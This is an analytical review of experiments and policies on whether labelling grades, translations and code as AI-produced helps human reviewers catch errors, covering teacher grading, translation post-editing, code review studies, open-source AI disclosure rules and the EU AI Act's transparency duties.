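The teachers had the correct answer in front of them, which makes the experiment a good test of deference. When an error is hidden, a reviewer who passes it may have deferred or may just not have seen it. But a teacher who can see four ticks and one cross, and still leaves the mark at 5, probably saw the error. The paper's title asks why experts "miss" AI's errors, but many of these teachers may have noticed the error and decided not to correct it, or to correct it only partly.

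For the same reason, the experiment provides almost no evidence about how a label affects the search for errors. A label could make teachers more willing to accept a verdict they can see is doubtful, and also make them read an unmarked essay more carefully. The experiment included only the judging of verdicts, so Goulas and colleagues' claim that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to find subtle ones doesn't follow from it.

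The study also included no correct marks. Every 5 was wrong by three points, so any teacher who moved it towards the fair mark did better, whatever the reason. A teacher who distrusted every mark from a colleague would have looked like an excellent reviewer. The researchers would have needed some exercises where the suggested mark was right, and more than one exercise per teacher, to learn whether the label changed teachers' ability to tell right marks from wrong ones or only their readiness to change a mark. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a follow-up trial that Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos registered in 2025, should help because it tests whether explanations and information about context let teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

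Real grading differs from this task in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Teachers with a pile of 90 essays are tired and hurried, which may make them rely on any mark they are given. But an essay has no list of ticks and crosses, so teachers have to read it to form a view, which they may then trust more. The teachers in the experiment spent a median of about seven minutes on the whole survey, and no student's grade depended on it.

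### Telling translators where a text came from

Translation agencies often have a second translator check a text before the client sees it. The industry calls this revision when a person wrote the translation and post-editing when a machine did. The two names also describe different jobs, since post-editors usually learn to work fast and keep as much of the machine's wording as they can. An experimenter who tells someone to "post-edit" a text therefore reveals where it came from and also hints at how much to change.

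Joke Daems and Lieve Macken separated the label from the text in a 2020 book chapter, *Post-Editing Human Translations and Revising Machine Translations*. They asked professional translators to revise or post-edit translations from English into Dutch, and misled some of them about the source. Some "revisers" actually had a machine translation, and some "post-editors" had a human one. As Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student*, revision quality, summarise it, the professionals changed the machine translation most when they thought a person had written it, and this also produced the greatest improvement in quality. ("NMT" is neural machine translation and "HT" is human translation.)

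In a review of the book, Sánchez Castany reports that the human translations ended up better when the professionals believed a machine had written them. A false label therefore led to better work on both human and machine translations, so the results don't show that people check a colleague's work better than a machine's. If a label helped by directing people to the typical errors of the named source, a false one should have made their work worse, because they would have looked for the wrong errors.

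Perhaps a text that doesn't match its label surprises translators and makes them read more carefully, while those who get what they expect may fall into a routine. Nobody has tested this, and an organisation couldn't mislabel texts for long anyway, since its reviewers would soon stop believing the labels.

Sánchez Castany notes that many of the additional changes to the machine translation were preferential, meaning that the translator swapped one acceptable wording for another. The translators who thought they were revising a colleague's work therefore corrected more errors but also altered more sound text, which looks at least partly like a lower criterion for making changes. Preferential changes, the equivalent of false alarms, take time and may annoy the person who wrote the original wording.

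*Do translator trainees trust machine translation?* (Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that is better suited to separating these possibilities, because half of the sentences it used needed no correction. The researchers gave 47 master's students in Italy the same machine translation of two university course descriptions, in chemistry and pharmacy. They told 24 students that a person had translated it and 23 that a machine had.

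| | Told a person translated it | Told a machine translated it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words, faulty sentences | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| Edits per 100 words, correct sentences | 7.3 | 9.0 |

Students who knew that a machine had translated the text edited the faulty sentences slightly less and the correct ones slightly more. If real, this pattern would suggest that the true label made them a little worse at telling the two apart, but all these differences could easily be due to chance. The label also had no significant effect on speed. Counting edits is a rough measure of errors found, since a student can rewrite half a sentence and leave its one mistake in place.

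Scansani and colleagues also examined individual sentences. One translation used a word that the project's glossary didn't allow and had "reaction" where it needed the plural. Both problems were spotted by 58% of the students who thought they were revising a person's work (14 of 24) and 35% of those who thought they were post-editing (8 of 23). With so few students, this large gap could be chance, and the researchers had picked the sentence because the two groups edited it so differently. Another sentence needed only one added word, but 54% of the students who thought they were revising made further edits throughout, while those who thought they were post-editing rarely made unnecessary ones. Both examples resemble the result for professionals, who intervened more, usefully or not, when they thought they were revising a colleague's text.

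Some reviewers might reasonably want a label because they expect machine translations to be worse, though the evidence for this was already mixed in 2020. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) mixed human and machine sentences in the same documents and asked professional translators to flag and correct errors without knowing which were which. The machine's sentences needed more editing in only two of the three language pairs. Reviewers would therefore have had good reason to be stricter with text labeled "machine translation" in those two pairs, but not in the third.

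Translators' preferences are not a reliable guide to whether a label helps. In *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions from machine translation*, Teixeira (2014) had ten professionals work with suggested wordings from a machine and from a store of earlier human translations, both with and without information about where the suggestions came from. The translators did not always perform better under the condition they preferred, and their preference seemed to depend mostly on what they were used to.

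### Students who guessed the source

Li and Daems studied what happens when nobody labels the text. They gave 16 master's students in China two short translations into English, one from a news text and one from a literary essay. Each student got one human and one machine translation without being told which was which, guessed the source of each, and then corrected it. All the texts had eight errors. The researchers gave serious errors a weight of 2 and minor ones a weight of 1, for a total of 14 per text, and used Daems and Macken's formula:

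revision quality = (weight of errors corrected − weight of errors introduced) / weight of all errors in the text.

A student who corrects two serious errors and one minor one, but adds a new minor error, scores (5 − 1)/14, or 0.29. A perfect score is 1, and a student whose new errors outweigh their corrections gets a negative score.

The formula ignores preferential changes, so a student who rewrites every sentence competently gets the same score as one who corrects only the errors. It also gives no credit for noticing an error and correcting it badly. *Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees* (Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, 2022) proposes a separate score that counts these failed corrections, because a failed correction shows that the reviser detected a problem. That score is more relevant to whether a label helps people find errors. The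 choice of score matters because Robert and colleagues got significantly different results when they compared several such scores for 11 students who had revised a human translation.

The students were fairly good at guessing whether a translation came from a machine or a human. They identified 13 of 16 machine translations and 12 of 16 human ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. The health professionals who guessed the source of replies to patients had a d′ of only about 0.6.

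| Text | Who translated it | Average quality when students guessed right | Average quality when students guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Machine | 0.20 (7 students) | 0.29 (1 student) |
| News | Person | 0.20 (4 students) | 0.04 (4 students) |
| Literary | Machine | 0.30 (6 students) | 0.29 (2 students) |
| Literary | Person | 0.01 (8 students) | None guessed wrong |

Li and Daems conclude that students revised better when they believed that a person had translated the news text or that a machine had translated the literary one. They suggest that these combinations made students more suspicious and therefore more alert. The numbers barely support this. For the literary machine translation, the difference between students who believed a machine had translated it and those who believed a person had is 0.01. For the news machine translation, the difference depends on a single student.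 Only the human news translation allows a reasonable comparison, with four students holding each belief, and the difference of 0.16 is equivalent to about one serious error.

The main problem is that the students guessed the source themselves instead of being assigned a label, and a larger sample would not solve it. A student with better English may be better both at guessing the source and at correcting the text. Finding errors can also change the guess. Half of the students who judged the machine's news translation mentioned a wrongly translated term as a clue. They found that error before they formed a belief about the source, so the belief can't have helped them find it. An experimenter can rule out both explanations only by assigning the label at random, as Goulas and colleagues did with teachers.

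The clearest result is that students improved the literary machine translation much more than the literary human one (0.30 against 0.01), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The machine translation had twice as many accuracy errors, which may be easier to notice than awkward phrasing. Only one of the eight students who corrected the human translation noticed that "calendar" was misspelled.

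In a related study, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026, *BlAInded by Fluency*) had 12 students each correct one of two French translations of the same newspaper editorial, both by GPT-5. The researchers had asked GPT-5 for more natural and varied French in one of them. The students who got this version made fewer edits and left more of its errors uncorrected. The finding is tentative, because only six students corrected each version and the two versions contained different errors. If it holds, errors in machine translations will become harder to find as machines write better, even if the errors are no more frequent.

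### A label on a verdict and a label on the work

The teachers were told that a machine had assigned the grade, while the translators were told that a machine had produced the translation. Teachers could defer by adopting the 5, but translators could defer only by leaving the wording as it was. They might do this even if they don't trust the machine, because they think of post-editing as a quick job in which they should change little. If so, telling them to check the text as thoroughly as a colleague's might remove most of the effect of attributing it to a machine. The same instruction would probably do less for the teachers, who had already been asked what mark the work deserved.

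*Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees* (Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, 2023) offers slight support for this view. The 11 students in the study did better overall at revising human translations than at post-editing machine translations, but they were not significantly better at detecting problems in either task. The label may therefore have changed what they did about problems more than how many they noticed. However, with so few students, the study could have missed a real difference in detection, and the human and machine texts were not the same.

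The two kinds of label also differ in how much they could help. A teacher who could count the ticks didn't need to know who gave the 5, so the best response was to ignore that label. Knowing who translated a text could be useful, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. The Chinese students expected machines to translate too literally and people to leave things out or misspell words.

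Some of these ideas were wrong. One student saw the mistranslated term in the machine's news text and concluded that a person had written it, because the student believed that machines get terminology right. If the text had been labeled as a machine's, this student might well have trusted its terms and checked something else.

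## Experiments with code labelled as AI-written

Researchers have put source labels on code since at least 2020, but have mostly measured how long reviewers looked at the code, what they thought of its author, or whether they accepted it. The two experiments that come closest to showing whether a label helps people catch errors had different results. One studied how people repaired faulty code, and the other studied whether they accepted suggested changes.

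### Patches from a repair program

The early experiments were about automated program repair, in which software searches for a patch that makes a faulty program pass its tests. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) recorded brain activity and eye movements while people reviewed patches attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the participants in that study were 37 students, who accepted machine-labeled patches slightly less often.

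*Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) reports that the students in its experiment admitted to a bias against machines. They justified it by calling the code labelled as machine-written "too complex and less understandable", even though a person had written it. So a reviewer can give a technical-sounding reason for a rejection that the label caused.

Bertram and colleagues ran an eye-tracking experiment in the same year with ten participants. All of the patches came from repair programs, but some carried a label naming a human author. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as reviewers looking less at the code and more at the tests when they believed that a machine had written the patch. The opposite may be better, because a repair program keeps trying until a patch passes the tests, so passing is weaker evidence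 that the patch is correct than it would be for a person's patch. Reading the tests would help mainly if the reviewer was looking for cases that the tests left out.

*Would you fix this code for me?* (2020) also compared human and automated patches, and examined how much people trusted them and how willing they were to reuse them. In all these studies, a specialised tool produced the automated patches by itself. Today, a label more often means that a person used an AI assistant and remains responsible for the result.

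### Repairing code that Copilot wrote

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people three small Java programs: one that finds a path through a grid of numbers, a calculator, and a system for managing a zoo. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make mistakes. Nine pieces of code contained 12 bugs in total, including one that gave a lion feathers.

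Participants had 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code. They could run it, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help. The researchers told 14 of them, chosen at random, that Copilot had written the code, and told the other 14 nothing about its source.

| Average | Told that Copilot wrote it | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Uses of search features, such as jumping to where a function is defined | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
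| Time spent moving the eyes between points | 2.3 s | 1.7 s | 0.076 |
| Time with the eyes fixed on a point | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Time reading the task instructions | 49 s | 67 s | 0.029 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

The informed group repaired about 1.5 more of the 12 bugs per person. They did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one, so a single unusual bug doesn't explain the result. But the p-value was close to 0.05, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 26 percentage points, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

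The evidence that informed participants searched more is weaker. Tang and colleagues treat any p-value below 0.10 as partially significant, and they compared the groups on about two dozen measures, so two or three would probably have met that threshold by chance. Ten did, which makes it likely that the groups really behaved differently, but any one of the weaker results could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues also conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, which were in the comments beside the code, but one of the weaker results seems to contradict this. The ratio of time on code to time on comments was higher in the informed group (0.233 against 0.179), which would mean that they spent relatively less time on the comments.

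The informed group may have repaired more bugs without noticing more of them, since a repair requires both noticing the bug and writing a fix that works. If both groups noticed 75% of the bugs, and the uninformed group fixed 60% of those while the informed group fixed 77%, the uninformed group would have repaired 45% of all the bugs and the informed group 58%, almost exactly the real figures. This is a serious possibility because the informed group used Copilot nearly twice as often, which could have helped them write working fixes. Twenty of the 28 participants had never used Copilot before the study, and hearing that it had written the code may have reminded the informed group that it was available.

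All nine pieces of code contained at least one bug, so the experiment provides something like a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. A participant who rewrote all the code from scratch, as some nearly did, could have scored very well.

The label had a good chance to make a difference because 11 of the 14 participants who weren't told said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written the code. Developers who use AI every day would probably suspect it more often, and would then learn less from a label.

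The participants were also inexperienced. Most were students, and 12 had just finished an introductory Java course. Sample logs in the paper date from autumn 2022, when coding assistants made cruder mistakes than they do now. Several participants described Copilot as good at syntax and bad at logic, and one said they would therefore check its logic more closely and trust it with repetitive code. Knowing a tool's weaknesses in this way could help reviewers search for errors, but the knowledge goes out of date as the tools improve.

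### Opinions of the author

A label can also change what reviewers think of the person who submitted the code. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report that engineers rated an author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI, although the code was identical. In the working paper, 1,026 engineers each evaluated a Python snippet.

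Butler and colleagues tested for this penalty at Microsoft. They point out that in the earlier experiment it came from engineers who had not adopted AI themselves. Those engineers rated the author 0.46 standard deviations lower, while adopters' ratings fell by only 0.02. Almost everyone in the Microsoft experiment used AI, and the AI label lowered competence ratings by just 0.03 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06, excludes a penalty as large as the earlier average. So the penalty may well fade as reviewers start using AI, though the two companies could differ in other ways.

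Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the label, which was a single sentence without any highlighting. Butler and colleagues searched the engineers' optional written feedback for mentions of AI and found them in 28 of 238 responses about AI-labeled code and 7 of 236 about the rest. This indicates that at least some engineers noticed the label, but not how many. The engineers also had to report the author's seniority as stated in the message, and only 48% of their answers were correct. Many seem to have thought the question was about the author's skill, so their answers aren't a reliable measure of attention either.

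The label showing the author's seniority did change opinions. Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior author's rather than a senior author's, but they left about as many comments in both cases. Since a label can evidently lower reviewers' opinion of code without leading them to comment more, ratings are a poor substitute for a count of the bugs they find.

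The number of comments is not a good substitute either. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one comment on each piece. After that, an engineer who found a serious bug and one who criticized a variable name just to meet the requirement could each have left one comment.

### Accepting or rejecting a suggested change

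*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how well reviewers tell correct code from incorrect code, because it used both. In the experiment, 385 developers reviewed a change that included a suggested revision, which is an edit proposed in response to a reviewer's comment. The revision was correct for some developers and incorrect for others. It was labelled as written by a person or an AI, and the code was simple or complex.

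Singh and colleagues call accepting an incorrect revision over-compliance, which corresponds to a miss, and rejecting a correct one under-compliance, which corresponds to a false alarm. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, a statistically significant difference. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

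However, the experiment could have missed an effect of useful size. By a rough calculation, even if equal shares of the two groups had accepted the incorrect revision, the true difference could be as large as 14 percentage points in either direction. This assumes that a quarter of the developers, about 96, saw an incorrect revision under each label, and that about half of them accepted it. For complex code alone, with half as many people, the difference could be about 20 points. The gap in Tang's experiment was 13 points, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

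The tasks also differed in how much a label could help. Tang's participants had to search whole programs for an unknown number of bugs. A suggested revision is short and responds to a comment about particular lines, so there is less searching that a label could improve. The developer mainly has to decide whether the new lines are right, and knowing that an AI wrote them may not help much with that.

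The result for complexity suggests that organisations might catch more errors by keeping changes simple than by labelling them as AI-written, but it doesn't show how complexity causes the extra misses. Developers who can't follow the code may become more willing to accept any revision, correct or not, which would be a change of criterion. They may also become worse at telling correct revisions from incorrect ones, in which case reminding them to be strict would only produce more false alarms.

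### Longer looks at labeled code

Khojah and colleagues had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. The files were about 77 lines long and came from two popular open-source projects as they stood before October 2021, when AI-written code was still rare. People had therefore written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference must come from the label.

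This label was much harder to miss than the sentence at Microsoft. It was a highlighted block of comments with the tool's name, the time of generation and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers also told participants to imagine a company that allowed the tool only if people labeled its output, so participants had reason to think that any unlabeled code came from a person.

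Participants looked at passages labelled as AI-written for longer. The main effect in the researchers' statistical model corresponds to about 40% more time with the eyes fixed on the passage (the 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is roughly 10% to 75%). The increase was largest for code that took a while to read even without the label. Participants spent an extra 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage and an extra 5 seconds (about a third) on a six-line passage with nested conditions. The label made no meaningful difference to the time spent on very short passages.

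A game developer gave one possible reason. When a colleague writes something strangely complex, this developer assumes there was a reason for the effort, but the same complexity in AI-written code just looks strange. If many reviewers think like this, a label makes them less charitable towards code they don't understand. That could help them catch a bug they would otherwise have excused because they trusted a colleague's judgement, but it might also lead them to query complex code that is sound.

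Khojah and colleagues also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than careful reading. The label had little effect on jump length, with an estimated increase of 1% and an interval from 7% shorter to about 10% longer. The researchers conclude that people spent more time on the labeled code but did not review it more thoroughly. Jump length is not enough to show that the review was no more thorough, because someone who reads a passage twice makes jumps of about the same length each time but checks it more than someone who reads it once.

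In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labeled and unlabeled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had looked for different things in labeled code, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected the logic to be right and checked whether the code was readable and consistent with the rest of the file, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The label could therefore make one reviewer more likely to find a logical error and another less likely, and an average over both might show no change in the number of errors found.

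The prompt makes the extra looking time harder to interpret. Fourteen participants said they had used it in their review, either as a description of what the code was for or as a requirement to check the code against. Some of them looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, which takes time whoever wrote the code. The prompt can also reveal faults. One prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, but the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit. An attentive reviewer could also have noticed the mismatch from the function's name. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the AI label, the researchers would have needed to show some participants the same request without saying it had gone to an AI.

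The experiment can't show whether participants found more faults in labeled code, because Khojah and colleagues did not score what anyone found. They put faults and poor coding practices into all four files only to make the review realistic, and told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

### Why looking, approving and repairing can give different answers

The table compares the four experiments with labels for AI assistants.

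| Experiment | Participants | Task | Did participants have reason to expect faults? | What the label contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | Check and repair three programs | Yes, repair was the task | A statement beforehand that Copilot wrote the code | More bugs repaired, more effort |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | Comment on and rate four pieces of code | As in any review | One sentence saying whether the author used AI | No detectable effect on ratings or number of comments |
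| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Accept or reject a suggested revision | Yes, the revision might be wrong | A person or an AI as the source | No statistically supported effect on decisions |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Review four files | As in any review, but with no assessment of performance | Tool, time and prompt, in a highlighted block | Longer looks at complex code, similar eye jumps, fault detection not scored |

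These outcomes can easily diverge, even for one reviewer and one bug. A reviewer who sees an AI label on the code that can make a customer pay twice might study the retry logic for an extra 15 seconds, then approve the change without considering that the same request could arrive twice. An eye tracker would record more attention, even though the reviewer missed the bug. A reviewer who had seen this mistake before might spot it in two seconds and reject the change, detecting more while looking less. Someone who distrusts AI might reject the change without finding anything wrong, and an experiment that counted only rejections would record a success. A reviewer who found the bug but couldn't fix it in 20 minutes would count as a failure in an experiment on repair.

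Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which time spent looking at buggy code correlated with the number of bugs found. Finding a bug is itself a reason to keep looking, since a reviewer who suspects an error will stop, reread the line and check how other code uses it. The correlation would therefore appear even if extra time had never helped anyone find a bug. In the chest X-ray experiment by Reed and colleagues, radiologists looked longer when they expected more abnormal images, but their accuracy did not measurably improve.

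Reviewers may also take the extra time from other code. If part of a file is labelled as AI-written and the reviewer has ten minutes, spending 15 more seconds on that part could leave 15 fewer for the rest. The reviewer might then catch one more fault in the AI-written lines but miss one in a colleague's. Researchers would have to count the faults found in both parts to tell whether the label increased detection overall or only shifted it from one part to the other.

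Extra effort may have helped Tang's participants because they could run the program and see the calculator's buttons in the wrong places, or check whether the path through the grid was right. The engineers at Microsoft could only read the code. If this explains the difference, a label will help most when reviewers have the time and tools to act on their suspicion. Nobody has yet tested this by showing reviewers labelled code and letting only some of them run it.

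Butler and colleagues have already collected much of the data needed to test directly whether the label affects how well reviewers detect bugs. Their engineers commented on individual lines in 1,341 reviews of code with planted bugs (eight in all) and in 447 reviews of a piece with none. Comparing those comments with the planted bugs would give a hit rate for each label, and the comments on the piece without planted bugs would give a false-alarm rate. The researchers would need to separately analyse the reviews in which a comment was compulsory, because engineers who had to comment on sound code may have invented a complaint.

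## Disclosure rules in practice and how reviewers respond

An experimenter can randomly choose who sees a source label, but in ordinary work this depends on rules. These rules were often written for reasons other than finding errors, such as copyright or the public's right to know. Open-source software projects, which publish their code and accept changes from strangers, have some of the most explicit rules.

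### What open-source projects ask contributors to say

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They found an AI policy in 245 of them, added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and classified all 281 by hand. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% say contributors don't have to, and the rest give no guidance.

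These percentages describe projects that have a policy, and most don't. Even if all 137 disclosure rules belonged to the 2,000 popular projects, they would cover fewer than 7% of those projects. The search relied on certain file names and keywords, so it probably missed some rules, for example on projects' own websites. Still, a reviewer on a typical popular project can't assume that an AI-written change will be labeled.

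When projects require disclosure, it usually belongs in the description of the pull request, GitHub's term for a proposed change and the discussion around it. Policies specify the description 68 times and the commit message 28 times. Reviewers normally read the description before the code. The commit message is stored with the code, so a disclosure there can also help a maintainer who traces a bug to that change years later.

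Policies differ more on what contributors should disclose. Hora and colleagues counted 56 requests for how the contributor used AI, 40 for the name of the tool, 16 for how much of the work it did and 9 for the model version. If a label helps mainly because reviewers then know which mistakes to look for and where, the tool's name is useful only to reviewers who know that tool's typical mistakes, and few policies cover how much of the work it did.

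Projects differ in how much detail they ask for. RustPython, a version of the Python language written in Rust, asks contributors to state the tool and the extent of its use in both the description and the commit message. Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to classify each change as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and promises not to punish anyone who misclassifies a borderline change. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, requires only a statement in the description. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for a note only if AI produced a "significant" portion of the work, so two honest contributors could label the same change differently.

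Requests, a widely used Python library, has almost the opposite rule. Contributors may use AI, but must remove any tag that names an AI as co-author and take responsibility for every line. A reviewer then knows who is responsible for the change but loses one clue about where it came from. The Zig programming language project bans AI-generated contributions. Under a ban, unlabeled code is supposed to have been written by a person, but this is true only if contributors obey.

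Rules about the contributor's own effort are more common than disclosure rules. Hora and colleagues found that 67.3% of policies require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, checking and testing the code before submitting it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation likewise requires contributors to its software to understand the code they submit. Such rules, if contributors follow them, reduce the number of faults that reach reviewers but don't help reviewers find the remaining ones.

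### Why projects want to know

*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) studied the reasons 209 projects gave for their AI policies. Among the 42 that ban AI contributions, 34 (81%) cited the burden on maintainers, 33 (79%) code quality and 24 (57%) uncertainty about copyright. All 34 projects that allow AI under conditions cited code quality and the need for contributors to understand their work, and 30 mentioned the effort of reviewing. About half of the projects came from a list that volunteers compiled to document the debate, and that list includes many bans. Bans are therefore more common in this sample (20%) than among the policies Hora and colleagues found, so the sample is a better guide to projects' reasons than to how common each rule is.

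Robles and German explain the burden by arguing that writing a plausible change used to take hours, so submitting one was evidence that the contributor cared about the project and probably understood the code. AI can now produce the change with little effort, along with its description, tests and even replies to the reviewer's questions. Reviewing it still takes as long as before, but the reviewer has lost a quick way to tell which changes deserve that time.

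Disclosure doesn't restore the signal that a contributor owns the work. Suppose two contributors each truthfully write "I used an AI assistant" on a change to a shop's payment code. Reviewers can't tell from the note that one has traced what happens when a request arrives twice, while the other has never opened the file. Robles and German therefore consider disclosure useful for transparency but not enough to show ownership, and suggest that projects may also need to ask for evidence of understanding.

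Several projects are stricter about bug reports than about code. NumPy, SciPy and five others accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but prohibit AI-written descriptions of problems. Robles and German explain that tests can help separate correct code from incorrect code, whereas a report of a nonexistent bug looks like a genuine report until somebody tries to reproduce the bug. So these projects don't rely on disclosure where reviewers have the least to check the work against. The Public Knowledge Project, which makes software for academic journals, instead accepts AI-assisted bug reports with a short note on what the contributor used and how.

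Some reasons for rules on AI use have little to do with errors. Of the 42 projects with bans, 15 said that AI undermines trust between contributors and reviewers, and 14 said that it stops newcomers from learning. rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026) raises similar worries about its peer review of scientific software, which is partly meant to build a community. A rule could protect trust or help newcomers learn without changing how many errors reviewers catch.

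### Labels for reviewers and labels for the public

In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommended that journals require authors to disclose, in both the cover letter and the manuscript, how they used AI. The editor sees the cover letter, peer reviewers see the manuscript while there is still time to correct it, and readers see the manuscript's disclosure after publication.

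The European Union's AI Act is aimed at the public. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of these duties. It did give some companies more time to meet one of them, the duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. New systems had to comply from 2 August, while systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

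Article 50 also covers organisations that use AI to write for the public. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they must disclose that AI generated a text if it concerns a matter of public interest. Text is exempt if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* confirms that the amendments did not remove this exception.

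A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written report on a council election without a label if an editor checks it first and the paper takes responsibility. Readers depend on the editor to catch mistakes, but the duty to label published text doesn't require anyone to tell the editor that an AI wrote the draft. The editor may well know anyway, or have software that detects the machine-readable mark. But under the exception, human review replaces the label regardless of what the reviewer knew or how well they checked.

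| Rule | What it makes visible | Who sees it | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RustPython | The tool and the extent of its use | Reviewers and later maintainers | Reviewers and maintainers |
| Deno | That the contributor used AI | Reviewers | Reviewers |
| Requests | A person who answers for every line, with no AI co-author tag | Reviewers and later maintainers | The project |
| Zig | Nothing, because AI work is banned | Nobody | Maintainers |
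| Medical journal editors | How the authors used AI | Editors, peer reviewers and readers | Reviewers and the public |
| Article 50, machine-readable marks | That AI generated the content | Anyone with software that detects the mark | The public |
| Article 50, text on matters of public interest | That AI generated the text, unless the exception applies | Readers | The public |

### What reviewers say they do

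Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten of the AI-generated kind. The practitioners also rated how much they initially trust the code to be correct: 64.9% rated AI-authored changes lower than human-authored ones, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated AI-authored changes higher.

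| Answer | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Ready to approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Ready to approve once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If doubt remains: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If doubt remains: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
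| If doubt remains: block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

These answers suggest that reviewers mean to rely more on their own reasoning when an AI wrote the code, and less on tests that the AI may also have written. They also said they would give higher priority to running the code themselves. But they didn't choose more kinds of checks (2.9 on average for AI-authored changes and 3.0 for human-authored ones). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports on a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries by the same research group. Respondents didn't consider AI authorship in itself a reason to reject a change. They were willing to review AI-authored changes that were limited in scope, came with evidence that they worked, and had a person behind them who would answer questions.

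The rise in blocking from 19.4% to 43.9% is weak evidence that these reviewers catch more faults in AI-written code. The question described a part of a change that was probably not wrong but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time. Suppose 10% of such changes are faulty and reviewers can't tell which. For every 100 of them, the stricter policy would block about 24 more, of which 2 or 3 would be faulty and about 22 sound. Reviewers would catch those extra faults by blocking more changes overall, without getting any better at telling faulty changes from sound ones.

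The question also assumed that the reviewer already had a doubt, but reviewers miss many faults because nothing looks wrong to them. In the payment example, a reviewer who never considers a repeated request has no doubt to resolve, so a strict policy on doubts will not stop the change.

People are also poor judges of how they respond to information about earlier work, as the skin pathologists were. Singh and colleagues recorded developers' actual decisions and detected no effect of an AI label.

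The survey's design may have enlarged the contrast. Respondents answered about human-authored and AI-authored changes on the same page, always in that order, which may have prompted them to say what they would do differently. They may also have imagined different kinds of change, such as a small fix by a trusted colleague and a sprawling one by a stranger's AI agent (a program that carries out coding tasks with little supervision). Rahman and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present the results as stated judgements. Even so, of the respondents whose answers on remaining doubt could be ranked by strictness, 46.8% were equally strict in both cases and 11.7% were less strict with AI.

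### What repositories record

Records of real reviews avoid the problems of self-report. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories (which store a project's code and its history). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 15.9% had any visible participation by a person, and the rest had comments only from AI reviewers.

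This looks like wholesale neglect, but the picture changes when agents' and people's pull requests come from the same repositories.

| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Visible human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
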